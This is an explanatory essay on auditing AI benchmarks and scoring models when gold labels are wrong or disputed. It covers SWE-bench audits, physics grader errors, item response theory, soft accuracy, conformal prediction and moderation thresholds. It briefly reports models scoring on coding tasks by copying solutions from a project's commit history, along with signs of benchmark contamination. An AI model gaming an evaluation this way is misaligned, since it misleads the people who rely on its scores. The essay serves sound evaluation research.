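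These tests serve as gold labels, but the maintainers wrote them to check one particular fix, so they may reject a different fix that works equally well.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

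| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests check unstated requirements | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| All faults | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

One task with overly strict tests concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The task, described in a report, is to make the diagrams show the type hints that programmers add to their code. The maintainers' fix added a function called "get_annotation", which the tests import by name. That name doesn't appear in the report, so a working solution that uses a different name fails before the tests check the diagram.

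A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has tests for unstated requirements. The bug report says that a function for solving equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p) misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The maintainers fixed this bug and two others in one change, and the tests cover all three. A model that fixes exactly what the bug report describes can therefore fail.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark, and the true share may be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, close to the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

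GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task did not ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the software involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI treats this as a sign of contamination, meaning that the training data included material about the test. Faulty tasks make contamination worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet requirements that nobody could infer from the task description.

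### When the replacement is faulty too

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Within five months it audited SWE-Bench Pro too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter read the instructions, tests and attempted solutions for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents ran the code and studied the failures before a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks were judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%).

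The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. The two groups differed most on tests that check too little and can let an incomplete fix pass. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The other faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specify one space, but the hidden test requires two.

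The best pass rate on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is surprising if about 30% of the tasks are broken. The engineers counted 65.9% of the tasks as sound, so a model that passed all of those would need another 14.4 points from broken tasks to reach 80.3%. Tasks with lenient tests could account for up to 9.4 of those points. At least 5 points must then have come from the other broken tasks, which means the model passed at least about one in five of them.

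The model may have guessed some hidden requirements correctly, and the reviewers may have been too harsh on some tasks. The model may also have known the answers. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solution from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code. Strict tests lower the score, while lenient tests and copied answers raise it, so an 80.3% pass rate is neither a lower nor an upper limit on how many such problems the model can solve.

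OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish either audit's verdicts on individual tasks. Without those verdicts, other developers can't recalculate their scores on the sound tasks alone.

### Separating the model's errors from the grader's

A sound question can still produce a false failure if the program that compares answers makes a mistake. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, sorted failures on six physics benchmarks into three categories:

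- Model error: the question and reference answer are sound, and the model is wrong.
- Grader error: the question and reference answer are sound and the model is right, but the grader rejects its answer.
- Benchmark error: the question or the reference answer is defective.

In one grader error, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the reference answer was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grader compared how they were written and gave no credit. In one benchmark error, the reference answer to a question about the angles between stars was −√2. The answer is a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, so it cannot be negative. The correct answer is 2 − √2.

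On four of the benchmarks, physics PhD students reviewed the 250 questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. They attributed 143 rejections to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 12 (4.8%) to the model. The model's physics may have been wrong on more than 12 questions, because a defective question counted as a benchmark error even if the model had also made a mistake.

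Ansari and colleagues then corrected the grading, repaired or dropped the faulty questions, and retested the models. The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy over several attempts.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
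| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Some of these gains are less informative than they look. On HLE-Physics, the original score is equivalent to about 95.5 correct answers out of 202. If the model had earned no credit on the 86 dropped questions, removing them alone would have raised the score to 95.5 / 116 = 82%, slightly above the actual new score. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores cover different questions, but add that the model had often solved the excluded ones correctly.

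CMT-Benchmark provides better evidence. Experts reviewed every question, whether or not the model had failed it, then repaired 29 and dropped one. The grader stayed the same, so the 26-point rise comes almost entirely from the repairs. On CritPt, most of the gap came from the evaluation. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the challenges with their original wording when Ansari and colleagues used their own grading and reference answers. The official answers are secret, so they had to derive their own and could not compare the two sets.

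### Finding bad labels from the pattern of answers

Expert review is expensive, so it helps to know where to look. Item response theory, which comes from research on human exams, estimates each test-taker's ability and then examines how the answers to one question vary with it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, apply it to language models:

P(model's answer matches the gold label) = c + (d − c) × σ(a × (θ − b))

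Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability passes difficulty, and the parameter a controls how sharply. A very weak model matches the label with probability c and a very strong one with probability d. On a sound item, d should be close to 1. If the label is wrong, stronger models are less likely to match it, so d should be close to 0.

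Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. They flag the item if the second curve fits better:

Δ = average log-likelihood with d = 0 − average log-likelihood with d = 1

Suppose six of ten weak models match the label but only one of ten strong models does. A falling curve can fit both rates, giving an average log-likelihood of −0.499. A rising curve can do no better than a flat 35%, giving −0.647. The difference, Δ, is 0.148, and the item goes to a reviewer. If the strong models had matched the label more often than the weak ones, the rising curve would have fitted better, however hard the item was.

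The researchers tested 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, and the method flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Excluding items with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong label. These figures rely on GPT-5.4's judgement after reading arguments for both sides, although people also reviewed the items with the highest scores.

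Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the label is simpler than the item-response method and did almost as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. The item-response method's precision in the top 100 fell from 98% with all 114 models to 71% with seven, so anyone with only a few models might as well count disagreements.

Land and Bikel traced many faults to how the benchmarks were built. Some labels came from mechanical rules, which in one case ranked a one-sentence description of a recipe above the full recipe. Others came unchanged from older datasets. In one arithmetic problem, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days, and the gold answer is 150. The correct answer, 240, isn't among the options.

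Other items are ambiguous. In one, a carriage costs $15 for the first paid hour and "each hour after that is twice the cost". Three paid hours come to $75 if each later hour costs twice as much as the first, and $105 if the price doubles every hour. The gold answer is $75, but most models answered $105.

Labels confirmed to be wrong can also help detect contamination. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels that the method had flagged on preference tasks, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers may have trained it on the benchmark's data or tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel consider the result a reason to investigate but not proof.

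### From a failed item to a decision

The forum can check its test set by flagging suspicious comments, having people review them, identifying the fault and then choosing a remedy. For flagging, Yuan and colleagues used five rules on a collection of questions about images. They flagged a question if any of these was true:

- Every model failed it.
- Most answers agreed with one another but not with the gold answer.
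- The two most popular answers were nearly tied.
- The answers were widely scattered.
- The grading program could not find an answer in more than half of the responses.

The rules flagged 5,477 of 8,831 questions. Five language models then assessed these, and people checked the ones the models marked as faulty and confirmed that 1,569 were. Most flagged questions therefore stayed in the test, which is a reason to treat a flag only as a request for review.

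Reviewers should answer the item themselves before they see the gold label or the model's answer. Ansari and colleagues asked for this on CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, but on the other four benchmarks the students saw an AI-written review first, which saves time but may have influenced their verdicts. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues' five models each saw all the first-round verdicts before their final vote, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent votes would be.

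The remedy depends on the fault:

| What the reviewers find | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The item is sound and the model is wrong | The model overlooks a special case that the question allows | Keep the item |
| The grader rejects a correct answer | P/(3√6) instead of √6P/18 | Fix the grader and regrade every model |
| The gold answer is wrong | −√2 instead of 2 − √2 | Correct the answer |
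| A necessary fact is missing | Two common conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four | State the convention |
| The test checks an unstated requirement | The function must be called "get_annotation" | State the requirement or remove the check |
| Two readings are reasonable | $75 or $105 | Reword the question or accept both answers |
| Nothing determines the answer | A question asks for an electron's flight time but gives no distance or speed | Drop the item |

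Repairing an item keeps its topic in the test, but it takes an expert and can make the task easier. For example, telling the model to write a function called "get_annotation" reveals part of the solution, so rewriting the test to check the diagram would be better. Dropping items takes less work but changes what the test covers. HLE-Physics lost 43% of its questions this way.

Accepting several answers is appropriate when the intended reading doesn't matter or nobody can say what it was. An unclear question can stay as it is if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model notices ambiguity and asks for clarification. The forum should also keep comments that its annotators legitimately disagree about, since the model will receive similar comments in use.

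Repairs to test questions also need checking. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reviews an experiment in which language models rewrote flawed questions. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had new flaws. Audit software can also fail unnoticed. In *Auditing the Audit* (2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang changed the format of test questions to see whether scores would stay stable. On two benchmarks, one of these changes never reached the program that scored the models, so the scores looked perfectly stable. While repairing their software, they introduced another bug with a similar effect.

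After the repairs, the forum should rerun every model it wants to compare and keep the old version of the test. Ganhotra recommends publishing what an audit found and removed, along with a second score on the cleaner items. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) notes that *HLE-Verified* keeps a separate group for uncertain items, so reviewers don't have to reach a verdict on every question.

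### How a check can mislead

Checking only the items that one model fails favours that model. Suppose two models each label 90% of 1,000 comments correctly and make their mistakes independently. The gold label is wrong on 100 of the comments, and the forum reviews only the comments that model A fails.

A gives the right answer on 90 of the mislabelled comments, so the reviewers find and correct those labels. On the other ten, A's mistake matches the wrong label, so nobody checks them. A now scores 91.0%. B scores 89.2%, partly because it loses marks for correct answers on nine of the ten unchecked comments. The audit has created a gap of 1.8 points between equally good models.

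The physics audit may have had a similar effect. Its reviewers saw only the HLE-Physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and that model's lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3.0. *Jais 3* reduces this risk by reviewing every item that at least one of several strong models fails. This still misses faults in items that all of the models pass, such as lenient tests and wrong labels that every model has learned to match. The forum should therefore add a random sample of passed items to the review.

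Reviewers also disagree. Two students reviewed 196 of the physics questions and chose different categories for 56 (29%), which a third review then settled. In 34 of those cases, they disagreed only about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. In the other 22 (11% of the 196), they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. If a third reviewer can't settle such a case by pointing to a fact or a written rule, the question may be ambiguous. The forum can then mark it as uncertain and report the score with and without it.

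A careless audit can also remove the most useful items. All 12 of Yuan and colleagues' models failed 695 of the original 23,250 image questions, but people confirmed faults in only 27.8% of these. Dropping all 695 would have discarded about 500 questions with no confirmed fault. But the proportion varies greatly between benchmarks. In Land and Bikel's data, all the language models apart from the specialised reward models failed the same 27 items, and all 27 had a wrong or debatable label.

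Even the item-response method can flag a question that is hard but correctly labeled. It flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. Weaker models guessed at random, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer, which produces the same falling curve as a wrong label. Land and Bikel assumed that all the GPQA labels were correct, so some of the six may be real errors. Only someone who knows the subject can tell, and a reviewer who can't name a specific fault should leave the question in the test.

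## Scoring a model when no single answer is right

After the forum's owners remove the flawed items from the test set, it still contains comments that people legitimately read in different ways. Each comment has ten votes, and the owners want a score that measures how good their model is. Most projects use accuracy against the majority label.

### What accuracy rewards and hides

Accuracy counts a model as correct on the six-to-four comment if it gives "offensive" a probability of 51%, 60% or 99%, and as wrong if it gives 49%. It therefore doesn't distinguish a model whose probabilities match how people divide from one that puts almost all its probability on the majority's answer.

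People also score badly on such comments. Suppose an eleventh annotator, as careful as the other ten, labels 100 comments on which 60% of people choose the majority label. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, compare this to tossing a biased coin:

expected accuracy of a new expert = p

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

Here p is the share of experts who choose the majority label, and N is the number of items. The new annotator should score about 60%, give or take 5 points, and has roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of reaching 80%. A random guesser scores about 50%. With only ten comments, the annotator reaches 80% about 17% of the time and the guesser about 5%, so a small test can easily rank them in the wrong order.

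Elangovan and colleagues suggest that the same limit applies to any classifier, but a model doesn't have to behave like one randomly chosen expert. If it has learned which answer is more popular, it can give that answer every time. Its ceiling then depends on how often the panel's majority matches the wider population's. For the panels of five described earlier, on comments that divide people 60:40, it is 68%. A new human annotator scores

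0.60 × 0.68 + 0.40 × 0.32 = 54%

With a panel of 101, the model's maximum score rises to 98%, but the human still scores about 60%. A model can therefore beat every individual expert on disputed items by predicting the majority answer.

### What happens on disputed X-rays

Elangovan and colleagues tested their argument on 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Five radiologists had labelled each image for a series of findings, and their majority served as the gold label. Three other radiologists had labelled the same images. When the five split three to two, the other three matched the majority 63% of the time on average, close to the predicted 60%. When the five were unanimous, the other three matched them 95% of the time.

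The table shows the accuracy of the three radiologists and of Gemini 3 Preview at spotting medical devices, such as tubes, in the images.

| Panel's vote | Images | Radiologists | Gemini 3 Preview | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 points |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 points |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 points |

The model looks almost as good as a radiologist on the disputed images, but on the unanimous ones it misses things radiologists find obvious. A test made up mostly of disputed images would have hidden this, and checks of LLM judges against gold labels have the same weakness. Disputed items can even reverse a ranking. Across the findings, the older Gemini 2.5 looked slightly better than Gemini 3 where the panel split three to two, but Gemini 3 was better where the panel agreed.

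Rare findings make the comparison harder, especially with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases it finds). If a fraction m of the items is positive, a new expert's expected score is

F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

With 90% agreement, this gives an F1 of 0.90 when half the items are positive and 0.15 when one in a hundred is. This effect complicates one of the paper's most striking results. For an enlarged heart, the radiologists and Gemini 3 had nearly equal F1 scores over all the images (0.68 and 0.66), but on the unanimous images the radiologists scored 0.70 and the model 0.35. Only about six of those 162 images were positive, so about a dozen false alarms sharply lowered the model's F1. Its accuracy on the unanimous images was 91%, compared with 98% for the radiologists.

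Another test on about 200,000 mammograms is weaker evidence. No extra doctor had read them, so Elangovan and colleagues simulated one by drawing from the same labels that defined the right answer. The simulated doctor therefore always scores 100% when the labels agree.

The lesson from the X-rays is to report accuracy separately for each level of agreement. Elangovan and colleagues consider this essential when even experts score low. They also advise against judging models on a yes-or-no task from an overall score below 80%. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but their formulas don't prove it.

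### Scores that compare shares

Accuracy by level of agreement still scores the model against the majority label. To find out whether the model has learned how annotators split, the owners need to compare its probabilities with the annotators' vote shares.

The simplest measure is soft accuracy, which Kurniawan and colleagues adapted from remote sensing, where one patch of a satellite image can contain both land and water. If P(y) is the share of annotators who chose label y and Q(y) is the model's probability for it, then

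soft accuracy = Σ min(P(y), Q(y)), averaged over all items

It measures how much of the two distributions overlaps. When every vote is unanimous and every prediction is certain, it equals ordinary accuracy.

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) score compares both sets of shares with the midpoint between them, M = (P + Q) / 2:

JS score = 1 − ½ × (KL(P ‖ M) + KL(Q ‖ M)), averaged over all items

The logarithms are base 2, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose annotators divide evenly on a comment, so P is (0.5, 0.5), and the model predicts (0.2, 0.8). The soft accuracy is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70. For the JS score, M is (0.35, 0.65), and the two KL terms are 0.068 and 0.078. Their mean is 0.073, so the score is 1 − 0.073 = 0.93.

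| Prediction for a 50:50 comment | Soft accuracy | JS score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.69 |

A reader who sees a JS score of 0.93 will probably think the prediction was nearly right, although it gave one answer four times the probability of the other when people were evenly divided. Kurniawan and colleagues prove that soft accuracy never exceeds the JS score. In their simulations, the two measures had a correlation above 0.9, so they will often rank models in the same order and differ mainly in how good the scores look.

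Soft accuracy can reward overconfident predictions when there are few votes. If each comment has only one vote, the soft accuracy is the probability the model gave that vote. For a comment that 60% of people find offensive, the model maximises its expected score by predicting 100%. With three votes per comment, the best prediction is 67%. An owner with one label per comment should use cross-entropy, which doesn't have this problem.

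Entropy correlation compares the model's uncertainty about each comment with the annotators'. It can help the forum choose which comments to send to moderators. But entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which label has which share. A model that reversed the shares for every comment, predicting (0.1, 0.9) instead of (0.9, 0.1), for example, would have a perfect entropy correlation.

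None of these measures takes account of order. Suppose annotators rate sarcasm from 1 to 6, and half choose 1 and half choose 2. One model is certain of 3 and another is certain of 6. Both have a soft accuracy of zero, but the first is much closer. Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted shares would have to move along the scale to match the votes:

distance = Σ |share of votes at or below k − predicted share at or below k|

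The sum runs over the points k on the scale. The distance is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for the model that predicts 3, and 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.5 for the one that predicts 6. This distance treats every step on the scale as equally large, which may be wrong if annotators see a bigger difference between 1 and 2 than between 5 and 6.

Elangovan and colleagues are partly right to warn that soft scores also fail to separate experts from guessers on disputed items. On a comment that splits annotators 60:40, a model that always predicts 50:50 has a soft accuracy of 0.90, only 0.10 below a perfect prediction. On a unanimous comment, it falls 0.50 short. Soft scores should therefore be broken down by level of agreement too. But soft accuracy does detect overconfidence that ordinary accuracy ignores. A model that assigns 99% to the majority label on the 60:40 comment scores only 0.61.

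### What practising lawyers preferred

Kurniawan and colleagues also asked which of these scores agrees best with expert judgement. They used descriptions of legal problems that members of the public had sent to Justice Connect, an Australian legal charity. Lawyers had marked which of 33 areas of law applied to each one, and several areas could apply at once. The shares therefore need not add up to one, so the researchers used a more general form of soft accuracy called soft micro F1:

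soft micro F1 = 2 × Σ min(P, Q) / Σ (P + Q)

with both sums running over all items and labels.

Eighteen practising lawyers then compared the outputs of models trained in 13 different ways. Each lawyer read a description and chose the relevant areas of law before seeing two models' predictions, which made the predictions less likely to influence their view. They then chose the more accurate prediction, or marked both or neither. About 1,200 judgements produced a ranking of the training methods for each of two language models, the small RoBERTa and the much larger LLaMA 3. The table shows the correlation between each score and the lawyers' preferences.

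| Score | RoBERTa | LLaMA 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft micro F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary micro F1 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary macro F1 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| JS score | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

(Macro F1 is calculated for each area of law and then averaged, so rare areas count as much as common ones.)

Kurniawan and colleagues recommend the JS score and soft micro F1, especially soft micro F1 when readers need to understand the number. The evidence is fairly thin. With RoBERTa, the ordinary F1 scores did about as well as soft micro F1 and better than the JS score. With LLaMA, the JS score had the highest correlation, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. Each correlation is based on at most 13 training methods, and each pair of methods received only about eight judgements. The clearest result is that entropy correlation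 poorly predicts which output lawyers prefer, which makes sense because it ignores which areas of law the model chose.

A better argument for soft micro F1 on this task is that the JS score averages over all 33 areas of law, most of which are irrelevant to any given problem, and a model earns nearly full marks for each area it correctly ignores. RoBERTa trained on majority labels had a JS score of 0.985 but a soft micro F1 of 0.645.

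### When experts give ranked lists

Dermatologists looking at a photograph often can't settle on one condition, so they write a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions with the likeliest first. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied how to score a model against several such lists. In one of their cases, six dermatologists examined the same skin lesion:

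| Dermatologist | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical naevus | – |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Melanocytic naevus, melanoma or bruising (tied) | – |
| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag (tied) | – | – |
| 5 | Melanoma | – | – |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Melanocytic naevus |

The standard method gives a weight of 1 to a first choice, 1/2 to a second and 1/3 to a third, and splits the weight equally between tied conditions. It then adds up the weights and rescales them to sum to one. The results are called plausibilities:

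haemangioma: (1/2 + 1 + 1/3 + 1) / 8.67 = 33%

melanoma: (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3 + 1 + 1/2) / 8.67 = 27%

Earlier evaluations kept only the top condition, here haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. They would not have penalised a model for leaving out melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer with almost as much support. The weights are also somewhat arbitrary, because the method gives more influence to dermatologists who write longer lists. The first dermatologist contributes 1.83 to the total and the fifth only 1.

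Stutz and colleagues treat the plausibilities as uncertain, much as the Beta distribution treats the forum's vote shares. They draw many possible versions of the plausibilities, find the top condition in each, and count how often it appears among the model's three most likely diagnoses. In this case, model A's three were atypical naevus, haemangioma and melanocytic naevus, and model B's were haemangioma, melanocytic naevus and melanoma. The old method counted both models as right, but the new one gave A 70% and B 100%, because melanoma was the top condition in some of the draws and only B had listed it. Using a different statistical model for the draws gave 52% and 99%.

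Over the whole dataset, which covers 419 skin conditions, at least a quarter of cases had no secure top condition. A classifier's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points depending on the draw, and the old method usually gave a higher figure than the new one. Scores fell much further when a classifier's top two or three conditions had to match the experts', and this stricter test also changed the ranking of the four classifiers. A developer who picked a classifier by ordinary accuracy might therefore pick one whose second and third suggestions are poor.

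The size of these effects depends on a reliability setting that controls how much to trust the dermatologists. No value is obviously correct, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of values. They also reviewed some of the most uncertain cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs and only a little to mistakes.

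Later work has kept the lists but allowed for disagreement in simpler ways. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024) grouped cases from Stanford by whether all three panel members agreed, only two did, or none did. On the unanimous cases, the model's top three diagnoses included the panel's for 82% of photographs taken in clinics and 72% of those taken by patients, while Stanford's dermatologists scored over 90% on both.

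In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) gave dermatologists the same test as the models. They held out each of three dermatologists in turn and combined the other two's lists with the usual weights. The held-out dermatologist's first choice matched the top condition on the combined list 28.6% of the time, compared with 29.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best of three inexpensive models. On a looser test, which counted a match if any listed condition appeared on either of the other two lists, the dermatologist scored 74.4% and the model 68.4%.

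This is a good design, but the near-tie is weak evidence that the model is as good as a dermatologist. The test had only 78 cases, harder than average, so the first pair of figures could easily be off by 5 points. Weak and strong performers also look alike under these conditions. The sample was small partly because the public dataset had merged the three lists without recording who wrote what, and Dolphin and Knowles could separate them for only 78 of 318 suitable cases.

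### Sets of answers with a promised coverage

Rikhye and colleagues also let their model list more conditions when its confidence was low, from three up to seven. Its accuracy rose to between 83% and 85%, similar to the dermatologists' 81% to 89%, though a longer list is more likely to contain the right answer. Conformal prediction is a more principled way to choose the length of the list. It produces a set of labels for each item, and the sets are guaranteed to contain the right label at a chosen rate, called the coverage, such as 90%.

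The method works with any trained classifier. For the forum, with a target of 90%, the steps are:

1. Set aside 99 labelled comments that the model has not trained on. These are the calibration set.
2. For each one, note the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
3. Sort the 99 probabilities and take the tenth smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.22.
4. For a new comment, include every label with a probability of at least 0.22.

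If the model gives a new comment 90% for "offensive" and 10% for "not offensive", the set is {offensive}. If it gives 60% and 40%, the set contains both labels.

The promise holds because the new comment comes from the same source as the calibration comments, so the probability that the model gives to the comment's correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, which happens 10% of the time. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, but a poor model will need larger sets. The calibration comments must resemble the new ones, so the forum should recalibrate if its users or topics change.

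### Why voted labels break the promise

The argument assumes that each calibration comment has a correct label. If the forum uses the majority vote as that label, the guarantee applies only to majority votes. For example, if everyone agrees on half the comments and people split 60:40 on the other half, a model that has learned these shares perfectly gives the majority label a probability of 1.0 on every clear comment and 0.6 on every disputed one. The threshold is then 0.6, and each set contains one label. The sets always contain the majority label, but they contain a randomly chosen person's label only 80% of the time (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60%). All of the shortfall from the guaranteed 90% comes from the disputed comments.

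In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) found this problem in the dermatology data. They aimed for 73% coverage, close to the accuracy of their classifier's top three guesses. When they calibrated on the top condition alone, the prediction sets covered only 62% of the experts' plausibilities on average. Some sets left out melanoma even though dermatologists had listed it.

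Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, replaces each calibration item's voted label with one drawn at random according to the shares. In the forum example, 20% of the calibration comments then have the minority label, to which the model gives a probability of 0.4.

| Calibration labels | Threshold | Set for a disputed comment | Coverage of a random person's label | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
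| Majority votes | 0.6 | One label | 80% | 1.0 |
| Drawn from vote shares | 0.4 | Both labels | 100% | 1.5 |

Coverage overshoots here because a set can't contain part of a label. The 419 skin conditions left more room for adjustment, and average coverage met the 73% target. The average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions.

With one drawn label per item, the full coverage guarantee holds, but the threshold depends on which labels happen to be drawn. Drawing several labels per item makes the result steadier. But repeated copies of one photograph are not independent evidence, so guaranteed coverage falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, where α is the permitted miss rate. The guarantee is then 80% for a 90% target and 46% for the dermatologists' 73%. In practice, coverage stayed close to the target with ten draws per item. A third version sets aside part of the calibration data to correct for the repetition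 and comes very close to the full guarantee.

Even this guarantee covers only the diagnoses experts would write, which may differ from what the patient has, since nobody confirmed them. It also holds only on average. A method can reach 90% by covering every clear comment and only 80% of the votes on disputed ones, so the forum should check coverage at each level of agreement.

### From a probability to a decision

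A set containing both labels doesn't tell the forum whether to remove the comment, because conformal prediction takes no account of what mistakes cost. Suppose a missed offensive comment does three times as much harm as a wrong removal. If p is the probability that the comment is offensive, then

expected cost of leaving it up = 3p

expected cost of removing it = 1 − p

The expected losses are equal when 3p = 1 − p, so the forum should remove any comment with p above 0.25. In general, the threshold is the loss from a wrong removal divided by the sum of the losses from the two kinds of error. The same calculation works if p is a share of users, provided that leaving the comment up loses three units for each person it offends and removing it loses one unit for each person it doesn't.

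Because of the threshold, two models with perfect accuracy can lead to different decisions if they were trained on different labels. Suppose 30% of people find a comment offensive. A model that has learned the vote shares predicts 30%, and the forum removes the comment. A model that has learned the majority votes of five-person panels predicts 16%, and the comment stays up.

Accuracy can also favour the wrong model, as in this invented test with 1,000 comments, of which 100 are offensive:

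| Model | Offensive comments missed | Wrong removals | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 94% | 140 |
| B | 10 | 70 | 92% | 100 |

Model A is more accurate but does 40% more harm by the forum's own estimate.

Any threshold depends on the model's probabilities being accurate. Dolphin and Knowles asked their models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and the ratings were too high and barely related to how difficult the case was. The forum should instead use the model's computed probabilities and check them against held-out votes. Among comments with a predicted probability near 25%, about a quarter of the votes should be "offensive".

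A large prediction set is a reason to pause before acting automatically, but its size matters less than whether its labels call for different actions. Five harmless rashes with the same treatment need no further investigation, while a set of two that includes melanoma calls for a specialist or a tissue test. On the forum, a set with both labels could send the comment to a moderator. If a review costs 0.3 units, where a wrong removal costs 1, and the moderator always decides correctly, it is worthwhile when both automatic options cost more than 0.3:

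3p > 0.3 and 1 − p > 0.3, so p is between 0.10 and 0.70

A review helps most when the moderator has information that the model wasn't given, such as the rest of the conversation. If people have read the whole conversation and still disagree, a moderator's opinion is only one more vote, and the forum should apply its written policy or the 0.25 threshold instead.

### What to publish with a score

A single accuracy figure does not allow a reader to tell a weak model from a disputed test set. For the forum's model, the owners should publish:

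- the number of annotators per comment, and accuracy at each level of agreement, with the number of comments and the share that are offensive at each level
- the score of a held-out annotator on the same comments, and the score of a model that always predicts 50:50
- soft accuracy for the vote shares, or Wasserstein distance for an ordered scale, with the JS score alongside if readers want to compare the results with earlier work
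- for prediction sets, the target coverage, the actual coverage of individual votes and the average set size
- the removal threshold, the costs behind it and the total cost on the test set.

To score a held-out annotator fairly, the owners should leave that person's vote out of the majority and score the model against the same nine votes. They can also repeatedly redraw the ten votes at random, with replacement, and recalculate the scores to see how much they depend on who was on the panel. If two models swap ranks in many of these redraws, the test hasn't shown which is better.

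Publishing the model's probability for each comment beside the vote counts takes one extra file. Another forum, where a wrong removal does more harm than a missed insult, could then calculate the total harm from the model's errors at its own threshold without rerunning the model.
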